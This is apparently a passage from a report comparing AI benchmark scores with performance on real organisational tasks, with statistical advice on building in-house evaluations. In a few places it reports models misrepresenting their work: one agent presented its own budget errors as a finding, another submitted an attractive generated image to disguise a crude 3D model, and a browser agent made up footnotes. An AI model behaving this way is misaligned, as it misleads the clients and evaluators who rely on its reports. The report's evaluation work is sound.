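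Some of these differences make a model look better on a benchmark than it would at work, and others make it look worse. Vague requests, cluttered records, rules the model has to find and reviewers with their own standards tend to lower success at work. Better tools, the chance to ask a question or revise an answer, and a reviewer who accepts any sound solution can raise it. Adding up the figures from these studies would not predict the net effect for one company, because the studies used different models and tasks, and the effects may interact. In *EntSQL*, for example, the better harness helped more once the model had the company's rules.

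It also matters whether a difference affects all models equally. In *RealSWE*, shorter requests lowered every model's score by 4 to 8 points. The best and worst models kept their places, and most changes in rank between them were small. An insurer that relied on the original scores would have been too optimistic about every model but would still have chosen the best one. By contrast, changing the harness or correcting the answer key reordered the models or systems under test. For a buyer comparing two models with similar scores, the harness therefore matters more than untidy wording, and the buyer controls it.

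## Whether headline gains appear in organisations' own work

Some organisations have tested models on work that they or their clients needed done. These tests have fewer tasks than most benchmarks, and several rely on people to judge the results. But they combine difficulties that other studies examine one at a time, such as vague instructions, a house style and awkward software. In most of these tests, newer models did clearly better than older ones but still couldn't finish most of the work unaided. Models came much closer to doing so in web programming and in handling invoices, although the most capable setup did worst in the invoice test.

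### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do three parts of his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that he doubted benchmarks could show when AI would be able to do them. His example was GDPval, OpenAI's expensive collection of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it, but AI had had little visible effect on the economy. Companies can take years to reorganise their work around a tool that already does it well, which weakens this as evidence against GDPval. Ho's trials tested more directly whether AI could do the work.

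The agents failed all three tasks. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, he still thought it would be easier to start from scratch. The last task, which takes Ho about two hours, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. Ho put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 5% to 10% for each task.

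Hong and colleagues followed this with a larger test in October. They gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It attempted each task once, without human help. The researchers scored the results against a *rubric*, a list of what Epoch would check in an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task.

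Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. A model can meet most rubric items and still complete almost no tasks. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one independently with probability p. It then meets all ten with probability p¹⁰.

| Average rubric score | Tasks on which the model meets all ten items |
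|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On these assumptions, a model that improved from 65% to 80% would finish only about 10 more tasks in every 100, while one that improved from 90% to 99% would finish about 55 more. An organisation might therefore see little benefit from several releases and then a large benefit from the next. Real rubric items also differ in difficulty. If two of the ten were beyond every current model, a model could reach 80% without finishing any task.

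Hong and colleagues suspect that much of the models' 65% came from the easier items. In research design, for example, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra tested other models but set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could generate) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. An automatic check that the code ran and produced a report would probably have missed this mistake.

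Fable 5.1 had a similar problem with judgement when it designed a graphic. It received many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too cluttered to make its point. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Nobody had written a rule for how much to leave out, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

Fable 5.1 did meet Epoch's standard on one task, making a basic chart. The researchers removed the task from the test because the model produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find what models can't yet do, but it also hides some of their progress. If the task had been included and scored 100%, and every task counted equally, the average would have risen from 65% over 11 tasks to about 68% over 12. More importantly for an employer, the test would have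 included one task that a model could take over, instead of none.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on the work tasks as on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The two leaders tied on the work tasks and were three points apart on the index, too small a difference to predict a winner. Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The gain since February is harder to measure, because the October tasks differed from Ho's three and nobody scored the February attempts against a rubric. Still, the change from three failures in February to an average of 65% in October looks like progress.

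Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch's standard in November. OpenAI had promised "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in a heading in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The result and the heading could both be true, since a spreadsheet can follow an industry's conventions and still fall short of what a particular employer wants. But a buyer who took the heading to mean that Astra's work would be good enough for Epoch would have been wrong.

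Across the October tasks, models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Benchmark makers and developers using reinforcement learning both favour clearly defined tasks because a program can grade them. Epoch's results can't show whether the problem is what benchmarks measure or how models are trained. Models may always have been this weak at open-ended work without the scores reflecting it, or they may have had too little training in it, in which case more practice should help. Having only one attempt may also have lowered quality most in design and research, where people normally show a draft to a colleague, although Ho's 40 comments were not enough to fix the article by the older Opus 4.5.

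Another Epoch study suggests that the weakness in research extends beyond small office tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. These results are early and compare the models with a single paper. The standard is also high, since most research teams don't publish a new technique every month.

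### Freelance projects judged by a client's standard

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, an average of about $600, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept them. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

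The table shows how the rate has risen, using figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center developed the index with Scale Labs. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

| Model | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
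| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

When the last three results came out in July 2026, Import AI (2026) and others gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22. The current figure of 15.8% matches 38 passes out of 240, so the evaluators have probably since completed the evaluation.

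Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center considers the result unprofessional. Epoch's tests showed the same kind of shortfall, where work that looked nearly finished still needed a person to correct it.

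The gain is large, and easier marking can't explain it, because people judged every model against the same professional work. But the Center also changed how it ran the models. Opus 4.6 ran in a harness called Claude Cowork, while Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in Claude Code with added tools for operating a desktop and more than 30 professional applications. Each project could take up to 24 hours. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center found that this review improved results. The doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 could therefore be due to the model, the harness or both.

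The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is easier to interpret because they ran in the same harness. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 also costs more per token, and the Center set the limits so that most projects would finish within them. The gap of 18 projects is unlikely to be due to chance, unlike the gap of five between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. So at least some of the improvement in newer models carries over to many kinds of paid work, including work that is hard for a program to grade.

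The Center's attempt to replace its human evaluators shows how a test can be useful for answering one of a buyer's questions but poor for answering the others. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted its strictness until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched that of the human evaluators. It then ran the judge on two newer models.

| | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
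| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its scores were more than twice as high as theirs. It also showed a gain of nearly 16 points from the earlier models to Opus 4.8, when the gain was about five by human scoring. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive bathroom picture made by an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and malformed. Noticing this requires inspecting the 3D file, and the judge was as unreliable at operating the necessary software as the agents it was marking. An organisation that uses one model to check another's work could overestimate a new release for the same reason.

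Models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't do some work that is quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music. This supports the view that performance depends heavily on the kind of task. It doesn't show whether models fail at transcription because they lack practice, can't process the audio well enough or have unsuitable tools.

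### Office software and web programming

AutomationBench is closer to the insurer's letters. It comes from Zapier, whose software links other companies' business applications. In a post reproduced by eChai Ventures, Zapier's Wade Foster reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 28.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. No model had previously passed 40%, and Astra led in every domain the benchmark covers.

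The two models were only four points apart on Epoch's general index at the time (166 and 162, according to Lee), which is a little over three months' progress at the usual rate. The index put them in the right order but gave little indication that Astra would score 44% higher than Sol here. Even so, Astra's 41.4% would have been far too low for a company that wanted to leave its workflows to a model without supervision.

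The reason Astra improved so much is less clear. Foster's figure is for Astra at its maximum effort setting, and he doesn't give the setting for Sol, so longer reasoning may account for some of the difference. AutomationBench is also one of the five benchmarks at the top of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, so OpenAI had a reason to train for this type of work. Astra leads in every domain, so training on one narrow kind of workflow probably doesn't explain the gain, but training on office software in general could. Whether the gain came from such training may not matter much to the insurer, because it would probably help with the letters too.

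OpenAI also reports a gain in speed, which accuracy scores don't measure. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A company that runs thousands of tasks a day might value the saved time more than the higher score.

Headline gains carry over most clearly in web programming. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, ran its own test of 17 models as coding agents, with 63 runs each. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 79% of its runs and its successor, Opus 5, passed 92%, cutting failures from 13 to 5. Z.ai's GLM also improved, from 67% for version 5.2 to 79% for version 5.3. The leading models now score so similarly that they differ mainly in cost and speed.

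| Model | Successful runs | Cost of all 63 runs | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | 6.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | 9.7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | 5.4 minutes |

Switching from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would have given a Rails team one more successful run out of 63 and halved its bill. A headline score that measured only accuracy would have shown almost none of this benefit.

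The same model can perform very differently on different kinds of work. Fable 5 passed 90% of the Rails runs and 15.8% of the freelance projects, while Opus 4.8 passed 79% and 8.3%. Rails is open-source software that programmers have discussed on the web for two decades, its tasks suit automatic tests, and AI developers train their models heavily on code. All of these probably contribute to the high Rails scores, but the results don't show how much each one matters.

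The Rails test also produced results that a buyer would not have predicted. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 70% of its runs, while the small open model Qwen3.8-27B passed 76%. GLM 5.3 Flash, at 83%, beat the full-size GLM 5.3 by about two runs, which could easily be luck. Even the four-run gap between Sonnet and Qwen is weak evidence, because each model seems to have made three attempts at each of only 21 tasks. Still, a Rails team that cannot afford the leading models has good reason to try the cheap ones before ruling them out.

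### An invoice test in which the most capable setup came last

In the cases so far, newer and more capable models mostly did better. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes an exception. Its author, Rui Yang Teo, and a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a system of AI agents to investigate invoice errors for a company that handles more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. The system passes errors it can't resolve to a person. The researchers tested four combinations of a reasoning model and a document-reading model on the same 44 invoices, and Teo reports the accuracy of three of the combinations.

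| Configuration | Resolved without human help | Number of invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 91% | 40 of 44 |
| Budget | 95% | 42 of 44 |
| Mid-tier | 100% | 44 of 44 |

Every failure involved deciding whether two invoices were duplicates, which required weighing five competing rules at once. Teo attributes the failures to the strongest reasoning model being too deliberative. It hedged on borderline matches that a more constrained model flagged.

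The sample is too small to show that the premium configuration is worse than the mid-tier one. They differed on only four invoices, all in the mid-tier's favour. If each difference were equally likely to favour either configuration, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and that the results are not a final ranking. The mid-tier's failure rate is also uncertain despite its perfect record, because a system that fails on 5% of invoices would still get all 44 right about one time in ten.

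The scoring also favours decisive models because it counts invoices resolved without help. A cautious model scores lower, even if it might avoid mistakes on a larger and messier set. When a model hedges and the system passes the invoice to a clerk, the company loses a few minutes of the clerk's time, but it may pay twice if a model wrongly decides that two invoices are not duplicates. The test invoices had clearly defined errors, and Teo thinks that more elaborate designs may be worthwhile for ambiguous ones.

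The result does not clearly favour one explanation. The premium model may have been too hesitant for a rule-based check, as Teo suggests, or the prompts may have suited the other models better. The premium and mid-tier configurations also differed in the model used to read the documents, not only in the reasoning model.

In another comparison in the study, the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but had a cheaper model read the documents. The system used about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model first had to clean up badly extracted text. This is good evidence that the software around a model can change what it costs to run. A cheap scanner or text-reading program could similarly end up saving the insurer nothing.

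The invoice test gives limited evidence of how well models perform on an organisation's own work. All three configurations handled at least nine in ten of these invoices, so the buyer was choosing between acceptable options at very different prices. The test didn't compare an older model with its successor, so it can't show whether headline gains appear in this work. It also doesn't show that more capable models are generally worse at routine work. On AutomationBench, which also covers routine office work, the stronger model did much better.

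### Kinds of work that few tests cover

These tests cover only a small part of what people do for a living. They all involve work on a computer that ends in a file, a website or an updated record. None includes physical work or dealing with the same customers for months.

Even within computer work, money affects what developers train for and what outsiders test. Ho compared software engineering with writing in the United States. Software engineering has about 1.7 million jobs with median pay of $133,000, while writing has about 350,000 with median pay of roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives about $226 billion a year for software, about nine times the $25 billion for writing. Ho expects developers to put more effort into coding, both because of this gap and because improvements in writing are harder to measure.

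Kan and colleagues defend this kind of selection in their own benchmark, GDPx, whose tasks come from 14 specialised suppliers. They consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's occupation database, because AI's effects are spread unevenly. Choosing the most valuable fields instead is a reasonable way to follow the most advanced models, and Kan and colleagues note that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. But those less valuable tasks include much of the routine work that companies might want to automate, and a benchmark that omits them can't show which inexpensive model does them well.

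The insurer's letters belong to this group because each takes a clerk only a few minutes. The work is also too specific to one company for an outside test maker to cover.

A test of the right task can still miss part of the work. At the company in the invoice study, one regional division processes 97% of its invoices without human intervention, while another processes 67%. The obstacles, according to Teo, are suppliers with several bank accounts in different currencies, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes that the existing systems can't handle. A model that did well on invoices from the first division might do much worse on those from the second.

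## How to test a model on one's own task and narrow the gap

An organisation can test a model on its own task by giving the model a sample of real work and marking the results. The insurer could do this with a few hundred letters. The model's mistakes also help the insurer decide whether to change the prompt, supply more documents or train its own model.

### Choosing the test items

The insurer should use letters it has received, including the crooked scans and the ones with missing pages, because examples made up by staff would probably be too tidy. The letters should come from the whole year, since burst pipes are more common in winter.

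A random sample would contain very few letters with rare codes. At 1,000 letters a day, a code that comes up twice a month accounts for 24 of the year's 365,000 letters, so a random sample of 500 would probably include none. The insurer can deliberately test more letters with rare codes, then weight the results by each group's share of all letters. Suppose rare codes make up 10% of all letters and the insurer tests 300 letters with common codes and 200 with rare ones. If the model gets 97% of the common ones and 80% of the rare ones right, its accuracy on the usual mix is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 80% = 95.3%. A plain average over the 500 test letters would give 90.2%, because rare codes make up 40% of the test.

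The sample should also include enough letters where a mistake is expensive. For example, sending an ordinary letter to the wrong team might cost $5 in staff time, while sending a solicitor's letter with a deadline to the wrong team might cost $500.

| Mistakes per 1,000 letters | Ordinary letters | Solicitors' letters | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 1 | 95.9% | $700 |
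| Second model | 30 | 3 | 96.7% | $1,650 |

The second model is more accurate, but its mistakes cost more than twice as much.

Letters about the same event are another difficulty. After a storm, the insurer might receive 100 nearly identical letters, and a model that sorts one of them correctly will probably sort the rest correctly too. Qiu (2026) measured this effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using school arithmetic problems generated from templates. When each test had 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of scores across tests was 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

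The textbook formula for this loss of precision multiplies the variance of the score by

1 + (V − 1) × ρ

where V is the number of items from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. If the insurer tested 500 letters from 50 incidents, ten from each, and ρ were 0.2, the variance would be 2.8 times as large. The 500 letters would then be worth only about 179 unrelated ones.

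The value of ρ depends heavily on the material. Qiu estimated it at about 0.74 for the arithmetic templates but only 0.04 for the software projects in SWE-bench Verified. An organisation can estimate ρ from an earlier model's results. On SWE-bench Verified, ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects and the calculation allowed for the small number of projects. The insurer's simplest solution is to take one letter per incident wherever it can.

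### Writing the standard and checking the graders

The insurer should write down what counts as correct before anyone looks at the model's answers, because a plausible answer can lead a grader to relax the standard. Besides listing the 60 codes, the clerks need to decide what to do with a letter that describes two incidents and whether the model may pass an unclear letter to a person.

The standard for passing a longer task can combine several checks. *SKILLS* (Brett, 2026) tested models on telecommunications work such as creating incident reports and investigating orders. A model passed a task only if it called the right software tools, gave the required information and left the database in the correct state. The last check catches a model that describes a change it never made.

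Two people should then grade the same subset without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose two clerks code 200 letters and agree on 184 of them, or 92%. A model that copied the first clerk perfectly would score only 92% against the second clerk's codes and fail the insurer's 95% standard. The clerks should discuss the 16 letters they disagreed on, settle on a code for each and rewrite the definitions that led to the disagreements.

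Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly all answers get the same grade. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two managers each accept 90% of the replies a model writes to customers, and they agree on 88% of them. If each manager accepted 90% of replies at random, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which is low. The managers agree that most replies are fine but often disagree about which ones are bad.

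A program can mark the insurer's codes, but an organisation that needs to grade thousands of written replies may want a second model to do it. It should first compare that model's grades with those of the two people. Suppose the grading model passes 95% of the replies that people accept and 30% of those they reject. If p is the share of replies that are really acceptable, the share it passes is

0.95 × p + 0.30 × (1 − p)

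A model with 60% acceptable replies would appear to have 69%, and one with 80% would appear to have 82%, so the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 13. The organisation can work backwards from the formula to estimate the true share, but only while the grader's error rates stay the same. These rates may change, because the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was far more lenient with newer models than with the older ones used to adjust it. Someone should therefore check a new sample of the grader's grades at each release.

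### Keeping the set private and running it again

The letters contain personal details, so the insurer has a legal as well as a statistical reason to keep them private. It should check that the model's supplier will not train on the data it receives. It should also split the letters into two sets, one for improving the prompt and one for the final test. Brett improved the written instructions for the telecommunications tasks using results on those same tasks, and acknowledges that this may overstate how useful first drafts of such instructions are.

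The division is easy to get wrong. Qiu at first divided the arithmetic templates separately within each level of difficulty. Because a question could have an easier and a harder template, most of the original questions behind the smaller set were also behind templates in the larger one, even though no template appeared in both. The insurer could make the same mistake by putting two letters about one burst pipe in different sets, so it should keep all letters about an incident together.

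When a new model comes out, the insurer should run the old and new models on the same final set with the same tools around them, since changing those tools can alter scores as much as changing the model. It should record the exact model version, prompt and settings so that later comparisons are possible. It should also add recent letters each time, in case customers have started writing about different problems.

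A smaller test set can reduce the cost of these reruns. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' scores on all of MMLU from 100 carefully chosen questions, with an average error of under 2%. One of its methods chooses questions on which earlier models' results tended to match their results on other questions. This method can be unreliable for a model specialised in one field, which may not follow the same pattern. The insurer could use a short test like this to rule out weak candidates, but it should still use the full set for its final choice.

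### How precise the result is

Suppose a model sorts 80 of 100 letters correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random sample from a much larger population of similar ones. The *standard error*, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another, is then

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

where p is the share correct and n is the number of items. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 8 points, so it runs from 72% to 88%.

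This formula works poorly for small tests and for scores near 100%. In the invoice study described earlier, one configuration resolved all 44 invoices. With p equal to 1, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though the system could still fail on other invoices. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated tests with known true accuracy in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer items.

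They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z equal to 1.96. For 80 correct out of 100, this gives 71% to 87%, almost the same as the usual formula. For 44 out of 44 it gives 92% to 100%, which is much more sensible. The next table shows how many letters the insurer would need to test if a model got 97% of them right.

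| Letters tested | Correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| 200 | 194 | 93.6% to 98.6% |
| 500 | 485 | 95.1% to 98.2% |
| 1,000 | 970 | 95.7% to 97.9% |

A sample of 200 letters would be too small for the insurer to be confident that the model meets its 95% standard, but 500 would be just enough. These figures assume that the letters are unrelated and drawn at random, so a sample with many letters from the same storm would have to be larger. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, but raised it by only 10% on another.

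A model may also give a different answer when asked again. Testers can average several answers to each item, which reduces this source of variation but not the variation from which items they picked. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, averaging two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, averaging four reduces it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. If the insurer has plenty of coded letters, it should therefore test more of them before paying for repeated answers.

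Miller advises against lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier results. The model may behave differently at the new setting, and the overall score can become less precise. For example, a model that would get one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may now always get the first right and the second wrong. The score then depends more on which questions the testers happened to pick.

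### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose the insurer gives the same 200 letters to models A and B, with these results.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 10 |
| A wrong | 28 | 22 |

A gets 150 letters right (75%) and B gets 168 (84%), so B leads by 9 points. Only the 38 letters on which one model was right and the other wrong affect the size of the lead. If b is the number that only B got right and a is the number that only A got right, the standard error of the lead is

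√(((a + b)/n − ((b − a)/n)²) / n) = √((0.19 − 0.0081) / 200) = 0.030

The 95% interval is therefore 9 ± 5.9 points, or about 3 to 15. B is very probably better at sorting these letters, but its lead could be small.

If the insurer had tested each model on a different set of 200 letters, the interval would have been wider, about 1 to 17 points, because one model might have received more of the difficult letters by chance. When both models get the same letters, a hard batch lowers both scores and has much less effect on the difference. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision, and it is larger when the models' scores on individual items are more strongly correlated. To get the same precision from separate sets, the insurer would need about 350 letters for each model.

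Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual interval for paired results is also too narrow in small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. As a simple check, if each of the 38 letters had been equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 10 would occur about one time in 200. The conclusion that B is better therefore doesn't depend on the approximation behind the interval.

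The same reasoning gives the number of items needed to detect a lead of a given size. Miller's formula, for one answer per item, is

n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on a single item) / (lead)²

The 7.85 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real lead and allowing a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If the models still differed on 19% of letters, the insurer would need about 180 letters to detect a 9-point lead but about 1,650 to detect a 3-point one. In Miller's example, with somewhat less variation between the models, detecting a 3-point lead takes 969 questions. A small company may reasonably decide that a 3-point difference isn't worth measuring and choose the cheaper model.

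If the insurer picks the best of eight models, it should retest the winner on letters not used in the first test, because luck can inflate the top score, as it did on Chatbot Arena.

### Forecasting a result from the demands of a task

A team may want to estimate how well a model will do before collecting and coding hundreds of items. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method for this called ADeLe. It rates each question on 18 scales, including attention, logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and how unusual the question is. Ratings run from 0, which means the question makes no demand of that kind, to "5 or above". A language model assigns the ratings using written descriptions and examples of each level.

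The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 models on them. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question's demand is 4, a shortfall that can't be seen from an average score.

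The researchers trained a small statistical program for each model to predict its success on a question from the question's ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these programs with a fine-tuned language model and a predictor based on a simple numerical summary of the words, both of which used the question's text directly. The table shows the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

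| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used to train the predictor | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

ADeLe had no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but it lost less accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Its estimated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average, even on new benchmarks. It may therefore be better at predicting a model's overall success rate on a batch of letters than at identifying which letters the model will get wrong.

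Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives a more favorable figure, about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. This appears to be the paper's result for familiar tasks, where the figures for those two models were 0.88 and 0.87 on the measure in the table, which is not the share of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the figures were 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1, so the method was less useful for o1, the stronger reasoning model.

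Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to their data, which covered only 63 tasks and had very few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. They also tested only language models on text. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that its first version dates from March 2025, before much more powerful models and agents came out. To forecast how a current model would perform, a company would need that model's results on the ADeLe questions.

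The ratings can be useful even without a forecast. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks demanded with those their designers said they measured, and nine of the benchmarks scored 0% for the match. The insurer could rate a sample of its letters and look for public benchmarks with similar demands, regardless of their names. But the insurer's difficult letters depend on whether its definition of water damage conflicts with everyone else's, and none of the 18 scales directly measures that.

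### Building a test from a field's own documents

Some teams have thousands of documents but nobody to write questions about them. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) describes software that turns such a collection into a test automatically. The software picks about 300 key phrases from summaries of the documents and finds sentences related to each one. It then cuts each sentence off just before a specialist term and checks how highly a model ranks the missing term among all possible next tokens. For example, in a sentence about reinforcement learning that breaks off after "Experience", the missing word is "Replay".

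Models' scores on one such test, on the subject of artificial intelligence, had a correlation of 0.99 with their scores on a test that experts wrote from a textbook. A team can also generate a new test from recent documents at any time, so old test items in the training data are less of a problem.

However, the method measures how familiar a model is with a field's language, and a model can complete a sentence from an insurance manual without being able to apply the rule in it. Both tests in the comparison used word ranks, so their close agreement doesn't show that either predicts success at a job. Many commercial services don't reveal how a model ranks every possible word. The method is probably most useful to a team choosing an open model to train further. The insurer already has letters that clerks have coded, so testing the actual task is easier and more informative.

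### Matching the remedy to the cause

After the test, someone should read the mistakes and sort them by cause. Adding the missing fact or rule to the prompt and trying the letter again is often a quick way to tell causes apart.

| Likely cause | What the mistakes look like | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | The model succeeds once the fact is in the prompt | Add the document, or have the software search for the relevant passage |
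| Local conventions | The answer is sensible by ordinary usage but breaks the company's rules | Written rules with a few worked examples |
| Unfamiliar format | The model understands the letter but gives an unusable answer | A fixed format, with software that rejects invalid codes |
| Inconsistent work on a stable, narrow task | Mistakes continue despite clear rules, and there are many past examples | Fine-tuning |
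| Too little ability | The model fails even with everything it needs | A stronger model, or a person |

A poor result can also come from how people use the model. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose comparing a model's strengths and weaknesses on benchmarks with those its users experience. A large difference could mean that users have trouble writing prompts, or that the benchmarks don't represent their work. The proposal is mostly theoretical, but the insurer could do something similar by having an experienced colleague rewrite the prompt for the letters that went wrong.

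When a model lacks facts, giving it documents works well if they are the right ones. In the experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, retrieval largely removed the disadvantage on rare facts. Claude Code did better on company databases when experts picked out the relevant rules than when it had the whole document.

Brett tested models on 37 telecommunications tasks, with and without documents that set out the steps of a job, the company's rules and the required formats. The documents raised the share of tasks completed by 5 to 19 percentage points overall, and by 33 to 44 points on nine tasks that depended on rules found only in the documents. One model, Nemotron 120B, went from 59% to 78% overall and from 44% to 78% on those nine.

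The rules occasionally made results worse. On four tasks about the layout of a network, two models each got one fewer task right with the document, a drop of 25 points. Reasoning models sometimes replaced a company's format with a more common one. For instance, when the rules gave "g_5mn" as the code for five-minute intervals, a model might use the international standard's version instead. Brett concludes that instructions for reasoning models have to forbid such substitutions explicitly. The insurer could likewise add a line saying that a leak from the flat above never belongs under the burst-pipe code, however similar the damage looks.

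Brett ran each task only once in each condition and used a single model to grade the written answers, so small differences could easily be chance. The large gains on the nine tasks are more convincing because they appeared in every model and have an obvious explanation, which is that the models could not otherwise have known the rules.

### When training a model of one's own pays

Rules and examples in a prompt are easy to change. Fine-tuning takes more work, but it can produce a small model that does one job well. Early results from finance show that the choice of training material matters a great deal. In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published results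 with those of GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, and of much smaller models, each trained for a single task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging opinions on a particular aspect of finance | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
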